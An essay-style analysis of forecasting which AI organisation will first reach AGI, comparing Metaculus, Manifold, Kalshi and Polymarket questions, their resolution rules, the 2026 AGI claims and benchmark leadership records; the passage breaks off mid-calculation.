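# Forecasting which AI organisation will first reach artificial general intelligence, and reconciling linked markets on the event

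## The question and the markets that bear on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters most often expect it to come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI some way behind. Several forecasting platforms run a first-lab question, which lists organisations and gives each a probability of being the first to reach AGI, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. These platforms also run many related questions, such as what year AGI will arrive, whether a given company will say that it has built it, and whether the builder will be a business or a government.

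Some industry leaders say AGI has already arrived, but most forecasters seem unpersuaded. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). On Metaculus, a site that collects predictions from the public, the median forecast for the first general AI system was still 8 November 2030 in a copy of the page from 26 October, more than seven weeks after the launch.

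Investors have the most obvious use for an answer. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, traders bet on details such as the date and the lead bank. In The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers described such markets as part of how many investors now manage risk. Microsoft had a more direct interest until April 2026 because, according to Tech Trenches, its agreement with OpenAI let OpenAI stop sharing revenue once it reached AGI. A government deciding which companies to supervise would also want an answer.

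Market odds also reach people who never looked for them. In July 2026, ChatGPT began displaying Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches (Dina, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, 2026). There is little evidence that anyone acts on the odds of which lab will reach AGI first.

### How trades turn into a probability

A prediction market sells claims on future events. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes the standard form, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. On an exchange, every buyer of Yes needs someone to take the other side. Suppose one trader pays 30 cents for Yes and another pays 70 cents for No. The price of Yes is then 30 cents, and the exchange holds the combined dollar until the outcome is known and pays it to whoever was right.

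Now suppose that a trader puts the probability of the event at q while the contract costs p dollars. Buying Yes gains 1 − p with probability q and loses p with probability 1 − q, so the expected gain is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

When a Yes contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each one and has a reason to keep buying Yes. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% has an equally good reason to buy No. Buying Yes raises the price and buying No lowers it, until the price settles where neither side wants to bet more. That price is a compromise among the traders' beliefs, with more weight on the beliefs of those who stake more.

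This is why people often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. According to HR NEWS, the US Congressional Research Service reserves that reading for liquid markets, which have plenty of buyers and sellers at any moment. Even there, the buying price, the selling price and the displayed probability differ a little, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) points out. A price can also differ from the probability for other reasons, such as the years traders wait to be paid. When a question has several candidates, each has its own contract, and the prices should add up to about a dollar because exactly one contract will pay.

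A single result rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Kalshi's traders gave Angie Nixon about a 5% chance in Florida's Democratic Senate primary of August 2026, and she won by more than ten points. As HR NEWS says, one such miss does not prove much, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Identifying a poor forecaster takes a long run of similar questions, and the question of which organisation reaches AGI first will resolve only once.

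### Real money, play money and polls

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest real-money prediction markets. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* (2026), citing the research firm TRM Labs, reports that monthly trading on prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. Much of this trading has nothing to do with AI. In January 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

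Manifold resembles an exchange but uses play money, called mana, so traders have little at stake beyond their reputations. New users get 1,000 mana. When no trader takes the other side of a bet, Manifold can use a formula to fill it, and the formula raises the price of whatever people buy. Users create the markets, which helps explain why the AGI questions there are so numerous and odd.

Metaculus has no trading. Each forecaster enters a probability, and the site publishes a summary and scores forecasters on accuracy. One of its questions, MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...*, is about whether the developer will belong to a university. The 92 forecasters had a mean of 5.5% and a median of 4.0%, and the site displayed 4%. The median is the middle forecast, so a few extreme forecasts hardly shift it. In a market, traders who stake more have more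 influence, but this kind of poll counts every forecaster equally. This prevents a rich enthusiast from moving the result far, but it also gives someone who has studied the question for a year no more influence than someone who considered it for a minute.

AI may soon supply another kind of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to less traditional ones.

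### The questions and their odds

Two of the questions below are about which lab will reach AGI first. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025 and may stay open until the end of 2075. The Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* closes at the end of 2029 and resolves to whoever has made the most progress if nobody has succeeded by then.

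Announcement markets pay if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not the claim is true. Kalshi has one on OpenAI and one on any company. Their prices appear on two pages from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contracts (*When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*), and in PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). The Information gave a single range for Kalshi's and Polymarket's odds on OpenAI, apparently in late 2025. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* has separate odds for four laboratories.

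Other questions concern what kind of organisation will build AGI. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a...* is about whether the builder will be a firm that mainly sells access to its model through an API, which lets other firms' software use the model. The last row of the table is a correlated market, whose outcome is evidence about the race even though the market isn't about AGI. It resolves to the company whose model tops LM Arena, a public ranking based on blind votes between pairs of answers, at the end of 2026.

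| Platform and event | Odds | Participants or volume | Source and date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first to develop AGI | Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% | 61 forecasters | Metaculus, August 2025 |
| Same | Alphabet 35.2%, OpenAI 21.5%, Anthropic 17.7% | 61 forecasters | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Same | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% | 78 forecasters | Metaculus, 7 June 2026 |
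| Manifold: first to reveal human-level AGI | OpenAI/Microsoft 31%, Google 20%, Anthropic 16% | 51 traders | *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, 4 April 2025 |
| Same | OpenAI/Microsoft 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12% | 60 traders | *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, 24 November 2025 |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | – | Solflare, 3 April 2026 |
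| Kalshi and Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI "next year" | 11% to 15% | – | The Information, late 2025 |
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI | 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030, 62% before 2031 | – | PredictMarketCap, 28 March 2026 |
| Same | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | – | Solflare, 8 June 2026 |
| Manifold: each laboratory announces AGI before 2027 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI 14% each, Google DeepMind 12% | 11 traders | Manifold, May 2026 |
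| Metaculus: developer is part of a for-profit corporation | 87% | 129 forecasters | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus: developer is part of a government project | 11% | 97 forecasters | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus: developer is part of a university | 4% | 92 forecasters | MaxR, about October 2024 |
| Manifold: developer mainly sells a model over an API | 67% | 88 traders | Manifold, April 2026 |
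| Metaculus: date of first general AI system | 8 November 2030 | about 1,900 forecasters | Metaculus, 26 October 2026 |
| Kalshi: best AI at the end of 2026 | Claude (Anthropic) 66.2%, ChatGPT (OpenAI) 14.5%, Grok (xAI) 9.4% | over $8.7 million | Lance!, 14 August 2026 |

No one has bet real money on either of the first-lab questions in the table, and each drew fewer than a hundred people. The Metaculus question on the date of AGI has about twenty times as many forecasters as the one on which lab builds it first. The $8.7 million went into a contract on a chatbot ranking a few months away.

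### How the first-lab odds have moved since 2025

The main change on Metaculus between the copies of November 2025 and June 2026 is Anthropic's gain of 8.7 percentage points. It passed OpenAI, which barely moved, while Alphabet lost about two points but kept its lead. Most of Anthropic's gain came from organisations other than these three, whose combined share fell from 25.6% to 18.9%. Some of these changes may be due to new forecasters, since the total grew from 61 to 78. By 26 October it had reached 98, so the June odds come from fewer forecasters, and they had not yet seen GPT-6 Astra.

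Manifold's odds for Anthropic moved the other way in 2025, falling from 16% in April to 12% in November, while Google gained four points and Meta rose from 1.2% to 6%. These changes are weak evidence because there was little trading. The market's total turnover grew over those months from 3,536 to 4,670 mana, an increase only slightly larger than the grant a new user gets for signing up.

Shorter-term markets moved much more. In December 2025, The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that traders expected Google to win the 2026 AI race. By August, Anthropic's Claude had about a two-in-three chance in Kalshi's market on the best AI. The contracts may not have been identical, but the favourite clearly changed, while the favourite on Metaculus stayed the same over those months.

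### Different favourites

Alphabet leads on Metaculus, OpenAI with Microsoft leads on Manifold, and Anthropic leads in the market on the best AI. In copies of the two first-lab questions from November 2025, Alphabet was eleven points higher on Metaculus than Google was on Manifold, and OpenAI was seven and a half points lower there. The age of the copies therefore cannot explain why the two sites disagree. The Information found Google DeepMind the favourite in two other Manifold markets, so Manifold's users do not simply prefer OpenAI.

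For November 2025, an equally weighted average of the two first-lab questions gives Alphabet 29.6% and OpenAI about 25%. OpenAI leads only if Manifold's sixty traders receive nearly three quarters of the weight. Averaging makes sense only if both crowds were forecasting the same event, and the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled, give reason to doubt that. One question may stay open for half a century if AGI does not arrive, while the other must be settled in favour of one candidate around 2030 whether or not AGI exists. In the second question, OpenAI and Microsoft also count as a single candidate.

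The announcement markets fit the question even less well. Several companies can announce AGI, so their chances need not add up to 100%, and a company can announce it without having built it or without being first. OpenAI's odds of being first are 21.6% in the latest Metaculus figures and 29% on Manifold, while its odds of announcing AGI are 44% before 2030 on Kalshi and 14% before 2027 on Manifold. These average to about 27%, which is not the probability of any event. The announcement markets are still useful, because a laboratory that did build AGI would have strong reasons to say so, and Kalshi's announcement prices have real money behind them, unlike the first-lab odds.

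## Stating what counts as AGI, as first and as an organisation

To give OpenAI a 25% chance of reaching AGI first, a forecaster has to decide what a system must do to count as AGI, whether building it in secret is enough, and who gets the credit when one company trains the model and another pays for it. The platforms answer these questions differently, and some of their answers favour particular laboratories.

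### What a system has to do

Metaculus settles its question on the date of AGI with a list of tests. In a survey of AGI forecasts, Ånestrand names a robotics task, two sets of questions called MMLU (academic subjects) and APPS (programming), and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The results of such tests are hard to dispute, but a system could pass them all and still be narrow, and some traders expect this. On 19 April 2026, the odds on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* were 76% that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the first system to pass AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence.

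The robotics task helps organisations that work on robots, such as Alphabet and Tesla, and hurts Anthropic, which mainly makes software. Elon Musk expects Tesla to be first to AGI in humanoid form, according to Benzinga. The tests could partly explain why Alphabet does better on Metaculus's first-lab question than on Manifold, if Metaculus forecasters have them in mind, but nobody knows how many read the detailed criteria before answering.

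Manifold's market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* excludes physical work. A system qualifies if it matches human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. To match a software developer, for example, it has to ask sensible questions about what the client wants, work inside a large existing program and respond to colleagues' comments. A system fails if it keeps making serious mistakes that no competent professional would make, even if it is brilliant elsewhere. This test suits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products already do programming and office work.

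The market also lets wide agreement among AI researchers that someone has achieved AGI override the jobs test. They are a long way from agreeing. Early in 2026, a comment article in Nature declared the problem of creating AGI solved, according to Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*. In September, experts doubted that even GPT-6 Astra qualified, according to the Australian Computer Society's news site. If the Nature view had prevailed, the winner would have been a laboratory that already had a suitable model at the start of the year, and OpenAI's September launch would have come too late to matter. A rule based on expert agreement also favours laboratories that release their best models widely, since researchers will struggle to agree about a system they haven't tried.

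Another option is to let a judge decide in hindsight. One Manifold market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%. Under the market's rules, the first system "eventually judged" to be above 95% counts as AGI. This favours whichever laboratory really was ahead, even if it never claimed to have reached AGI, but traders may have to wait years after the release for a verdict.

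An announcement rule is much easier to settle, but it favours companies willing to claim AGI. xAI was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in Manifold's announcement odds of May 2026, whereas Musk's companies had less than half of Google's odds in the first-lab market of November 2025. Few people traded on the announcements, and the two sets of odds are six months apart, but the difference is what one would expect if Musk is quicker to claim AGI than Google.

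### Built, shown or announced

A laboratory can have a system for some time before anyone else knows. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published what it said was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody outside the company had verified the solution at that point. Antena 3's *OpenAI susține că noul său model de AI a rezolvat o problemă* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, says that OpenAI began training the model that produced it in late August and had the solution by 5 September. OpenAI described this model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched on 3 September. If that description is right, OpenAI's best public model was already behind its best private one in the week of the launch.

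In a hypothetical case, Laboratory A builds AGI in January and keeps it private. Laboratory B builds AGI in March and demonstrates it in April. Laboratory C announces in February that it has AGI, but it is wrong. A was the first to build AGI, B was the first to demonstrate it, and C was the first to announce it. A forecaster who predicted all of these events correctly could still lose money by misreading the question.

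Counting private systems favours laboratories that hold models back for safety tests or their own research. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). However, a market can't easily settle on something that nobody outside the laboratory can see. A Manifold user commented on *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* that there is nothing to bet on if OpenAI achieves AGI internally and keeps quiet.

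Both main platforms therefore require public disclosure. Metaculus's date question is titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which already sets three conditions. Manifold's winner is the organisation that achieves human-level AGI and is first to reveal it through demonstrations, peer-reviewed papers or other verifiable evidence, so a press release would not be enough.

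Manifold's fallback for 2030 may matter more than all its other rules, since it hands the market to whoever has made the most progress if AGI has not arrived by then. Let a be the probability that AGI arrives in time, f a laboratory's chance of being first if it does, and g its chance of having made the most progress if it doesn't. The laboratory's probability of winning is then

af + (1 − a)g.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 40%, f is 20% and g is 40%. The laboratory should trade at 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 32%, even though it has only a 20% chance of being first if AGI arrives in time. Metaculus's median date for AGI falls after Manifold's deadline, so its forecasters think AGI will probably arrive after that deadline. Manifold's test may be easier because it leaves out robotics, but much of the Manifold price probably still reflects which company traders expect to look furthest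 ahead at the end of 2029. This favours a company with a strong position today over one that expects to overtake it in the 2030s.

### Who gets the credit

Few leading laboratories work alone. OpenAI, for example, has relied on Microsoft's money and data centres. Manifold credits whichever partner clearly led the research. If Meta bought Anthropic and paid for everything, Anthropic would still win as long as it led the work. If Stanford built AGI with Google's funding, the university option would win.

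When partners reach AGI together and neither is the clear leader, the market resolves to whichever comes first on its list of options. "OpenAI/Microsoft" is a single option at the top of that list. Since October 2025, however, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, under a revised agreement with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Bets on "OpenAI/Microsoft" would therefore win if Microsoft built AGI without OpenAI. They would also win if Microsoft and Anthropic built it as equals, because Anthropic is further down the list. A forecaster who gives OpenAI a 25% chance should therefore give the joint option a little more.

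Musk's companies benefit from similar grouping. Manifold's option covers xAI "or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative", so Tesla would count. If a question listed only xAI, it would not count as a win for xAI if Tesla reached AGI first with a robot.

State projects need a rule too. Manifold counts a government's own laboratories as a government, but not work that a private company does with government money. Kalshi's market on whether any company will announce AGI excludes governments. Takeovers are easier to handle if the rules mention them in advance. For example, Kalshi's *OAIHARDWARE* contract, on a device that OpenAI is developing with the designer Jony Ive, names the start-up io "or its successor entity" after OpenAI's acquisition of io.

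### The claims of 2026

Jensen Huang has declared AGI three times, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The first was in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company, and Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then loosened this standard. According to Sherwood News, he said the company wouldn't have to last, and imagined Claude creating an app that a few billion people paid 50 cents for before it went out of business.

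On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August, Huang said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but he also called such milestones "kind of senseless", as NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings* reported. On 6 September, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. This time he gave no definition, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). His example in March had been Anthropic's model, so even someone who trusted Huang would struggle to tell which laboratory he thinks reached AGI first.

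OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to give the term "AGI" legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the contract reportedly defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

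OpenAI's terms with Microsoft changed on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) says that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, but the new terms seem to leave the panel with nothing to decide. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. According to Tech Trenches, Brockman seemed to confirm this in September when he told reporters that there was no longer a contractual trigger.

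The new terms could raise or lower the odds in announcement markets. OpenAI has less to gain from declaring AGI because doing so no longer ends its payments, but it also takes less risk because no panel can publicly reject the claim. Some markets may now include conditions that can't be met. For example, the Manifold market based on the Hendrycks definition includes a bet on OpenAI announcing AGI in the way "legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft", and there may no longer be such a way.

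At the Astra launch, Brockman went further than OpenAI did. He told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left users to decide. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment. If so, there is no obvious moment at which anyone was first. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him predicting that in a couple of years people will date AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes.

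OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI". *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, opens with benchmark scores, including 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, also tested Astra with its own standard software, and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left out its results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its charter's definition of AGI. Without those results, the claim that Astra is AGI rests mostly on problems with answer keys, though the omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

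### How markets reacted, and whether anyone should be paid

Huang's podcast remark did not settle Kalshi's market on whether any company will announce AGI, since it was still trading days later, on 28 March, and on 8 June. Between those dates, the odds of an announcement before 2030 rose by 14 percentage points. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, Polymarket gave OpenAI a 12% chance of doing so on 3 June, slightly below Kalshi's price two months earlier. All these prices predate the Astra launch, and it is unclear whether anyone has disputed an outcome since. The markets' rules are therefore the best guide to whether Brockman's remark counts as an announcement.

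| Market | Who has to speak | What they have to say | Basis for settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: any company | The company, officially | That it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, US securities filings or a list of news organisations |
| Kalshi: OpenAI | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
| Polymarket: OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created an AGI | Several sources, with no rule for when they conflict |
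| Manifold: GPT-5 | OpenAI, including key executives | On release, that GPT-5 has achieved AGI | OpenAI's official communications |

Under Kalshi's rules for its market on any company achieving AGI, as Solflare reproduces them, statements about "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems do not qualify unless the company also says outright that it has achieved AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" does not say that, and a personal opinion is hardly an official announcement. Kalshi's separate market on OpenAI has shorter rules, but it relies on OpenAI for verification, and OpenAI's own posts did not say it had achieved AGI. Brockman's remarks would probably not resolve either market to Yes.

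The Polymarket question is a closer call. Brockman is surely an official representative of OpenAI, and a trader who had bet on Yes could cite The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A trader who had bet on No could cite his refusal to declare it formally. Polymarket sends such disputes to a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and holders of a cryptocurrency vote if others keep challenging it. No is still the better reading, because Brockman was asked directly whether this was a declaration and avoided saying yes. But the rules of an earlier Manifold market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, allowed "statements from key executives". If a market on Astra had used that wording, holders of Yes would have had a good case.

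Metaculus's forecasters did come to expect the first general AI system sooner. Their median date moved almost two years earlier, from September 2032 in a copy from 15 March to November 2030 by 26 October, though other releases and a stream of new forecasters could explain some of the shift. The question also stayed open, so Metaculus had not accepted Astra as passing its tests.

The stock market's reaction was mixed. On the first day of US trading after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. That would explain CoreWeave's rise even if no investors believed AGI had arrived. The economist Basil Halperin prefers to look at inflation-adjusted interest rates. He expects each extra percentage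 point of economic growth to raise them by roughly a point, so AGI that brought 10% growth should push them to around 10%. Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cites work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Bond traders apparently don't expect an economic transformation soon, although a system could pass Manifold's jobs test years before it transformed the economy.

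### Why Nvidia could announce first

If Nvidia issued a press release saying "Nvidia has achieved AGI," then on a plain reading of the rules, Kalshi's market on whether any company will achieve AGI would resolve to Yes. Nvidia is a public company, the statement would be official, and it would contain the words Kalshi requires. The rules don't require Nvidia to have a working model, or even to have trained one.

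Huang hasn't clearly claimed that Nvidia itself has achieved AGI. His "we" in March and August could mean the whole industry, and his September post was about OpenAI's model. But he is willing to use the word, and he has reasons to. Nvidia sells the chips that laboratories train their models on, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Kalshi's odds could therefore rise just because traders expect a chief executive to become less careful with his wording.

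The same press release would not resolve Manifold's first-lab market to Nvidia, because Nvidia would need verifiable evidence that its system could do 95% of remote jobs. If OpenAI had trained the system on Nvidia's chips, OpenAI would get the credit.

### A wording for the question

The wording below uses Manifold's jobs test, because that test is close to what most people mean by AGI and doesn't depend on who has robots. It drops the fallback for 2030 and replaces the vague expert consensus with a panel.

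> Which organisation will be the first to demonstrate AGI in public before 1 January 2041? AGI means a single AI system that performs at least as well as a median professional in 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Five AI researchers with no financial interest in any candidate decide by majority whether a system qualifies, and may take up to two years after the demonstration. The winner is the organisation that gave the earliest public demonstration of a qualifying system, judged by the date of the demonstration rather than the panel's decision. Outsiders must be able to test the system as part of the demonstration. Announcements without a demonstration and private systems do not count. The credit goes to the organisation that led the research and training, whoever supplied the money, chips or data centres. A subsidiary counts as part of the company that owned it when the question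 opened, but a laboratory bought later keeps its own place on the list. A state laboratory counts as a government, but a private company with a government contract counts as itself. If no partner clearly led, the answer is "joint project". If no system demonstrated before the deadline qualifies, the answer is "none".

The takeover rule keeps mergers from affecting a forecast that is meant to be about research. The panel is the weakest part, because OpenAI's critics and admirers would choose different members. Even so, the verdict of five named people applying a fixed test is easier to predict than opinion across a whole profession.

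Because "none" is a possible answer, the organisations' odds will add up to less than 100%. To find an organisation's chance of being first if anyone succeeds, a forecaster divides its odds by the total for every answer except "none". With invented odds of 18% for OpenAI and 40% for "none", OpenAI's chance would be 18/60, or 30%.

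## A first estimate from who has led so far

A forecaster should make a first estimate before looking at market prices, because a price is hard to ignore once seen. That estimate can start from the record of which laboratory has had the best model. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead is equivalent to a little less than a month of progress.

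### Who has had the best model

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top spot between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed there for about seven weeks. The leading laboratory changed less often than the leading model, because OpenAI's new models repeatedly overtook its earlier ones. In the scores that Epoch published from data of 1 September 2026, the lead changed laboratories nine times. Globaia, a website that charts a later edition of the index, counts 12 such changes.

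The table below uses the scores and release dates in Epoch's September data. It covers the 915 days from the release of Claude 3 Opus to 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Record-setting models | Share of records | Days in the lead | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 70.6% | 668 | 73.0% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 17.6% | 208 | 22.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 11.8% | 39 | 4.3% |

Starting the count at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 would add 352 days to OpenAI's total and raise its share of days to about 80%.

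Leads have not been very durable. The laboratory leading on the first day of a month was also leading six months later in 14 of 25 cases and a year later in 9 of 19, sometimes after losing the lead and regaining it. OpenAI was the leader in all nine. Anthropic or Google led on six of the 19 starting dates, and each time the leader had lost its place a year later.

The 25 and 19 observations are not independent, because periods starting in neighbouring months overlap almost entirely. Thirty months of data contain only two separate years. The record consists of 17 releases by three companies, all of which were building large language models. If AGI needs a different method, the record may be little help in predicting who will find it.

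One change of method came during the period, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The model scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, nearly half a year of progress at the later rate, and OpenAI then led for 200 days. Whoever finds the next such method could get a similar head start, and six months might be enough to reach AGI first if the lead comes at the right time.

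The most recent change of leader is the least certain. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index by 161 points to 160. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and its analysis of data to June had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. By September Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 points, with a 90% range of 159 to 166 for its true score. If GPT-5.5 Pro had stayed ahead, OpenAI would have 84 more days as leader in the table, and Anthropic's share of days would be 14% instead of 23%.

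Another index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows Anthropic well ahead over the same months. On the day Anthropic's Fable 5 came out, it scored nearly five points above any other laboratory's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 1 September the newer Fable 5.1 scored 66, against 61 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. In late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at the top, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

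In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini led on a test of business tasks. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a nine-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra on the science test, which would put the new model at about 77%. A forecaster who updated fully on each launch would have changed favourites twice in a month.

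Overall, the second index and Anthropic's strong summer justify moving about three percentage points from OpenAI to Anthropic.

### Races to a fixed mark

The AGI question resolves to whichever organisation gets there first, so past races to a particular score are a closer comparison than time spent in the lead. One such race was to 50% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. On 1 May 2026, Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26%, Google at 23% and "Other" at 18%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard software in September, so OpenAI should win under the market's rules.

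The 22 traders correctly favoured OpenAI, but only slightly, since equal chances for the four options would have put it at 25%. Traders were less prepared for the speed of progress. In May, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance of a model matching the human baseline by the end of the year at 16%, and one trader put it below 1%. Astra came close in September with more favourable software than the standard test uses, scoring 99.9% according to OpenAI and 98.6% according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. In June, a companion market, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, gave a 52% chance that a model would pass that score before 2027.

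An outsider might have won under looser rules. In April the market's creator pointed to a developer who had scored about 80% on the public puzzles by wrapping fairly simple software around Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows a team from Nvidia reaching 85.1% on the public puzzles on 9 July and another entry reaching 99.0% six days later. The public puzzles are easier than the ones used for the verified scores. The creator was also inclined to count only plain models, arguing that the market would otherwise be about who submitted their software first.

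The same could happen with AGI. A small firm might take a leading laboratory's model, add good software and pass the jobs test before the laboratory does. The wording proposed above would still credit whoever led the research and training, usually the laboratory. But a panel could disagree about how much the software contributed.

Which company came first on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, depends on the score required. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Among these models, Anthropic's was the first to reach 85%, and OpenAI's was the first to reach 95% three months later. AGI tests have thresholds too,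 so a market that requires AI to be able to do 95% of remote jobs could have a different winner from one that requires 80%.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI used its own graders and announced its result two days before Google, which waited for the olympiad's official graders. A market on which company would be first would have resolved to OpenAI if it counted any announcement, but to Google if it required official grading.

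OpenAI did well in all three races, but it did not dominate them as it does the table of days in the lead. The margins were small enough that the rules could affect the results, and three races are too few to give any organisation a precise probability.

### From the record to a starting point

Averaging each developer's share of records and share of days gives OpenAI 72%, Anthropic 20% and Google 8%. These numbers are unsuitable as a forecast because they leave no probability for any other developer and would hold only if the next several years looked like the last two and a half. No laboratory has led for a full year without a break since February 2024, and Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is about four years away.

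A simple correction is to mix the record with an equal split between four candidates: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and everyone else together. The calculation below gives the record one third of the weight. For OpenAI, this means

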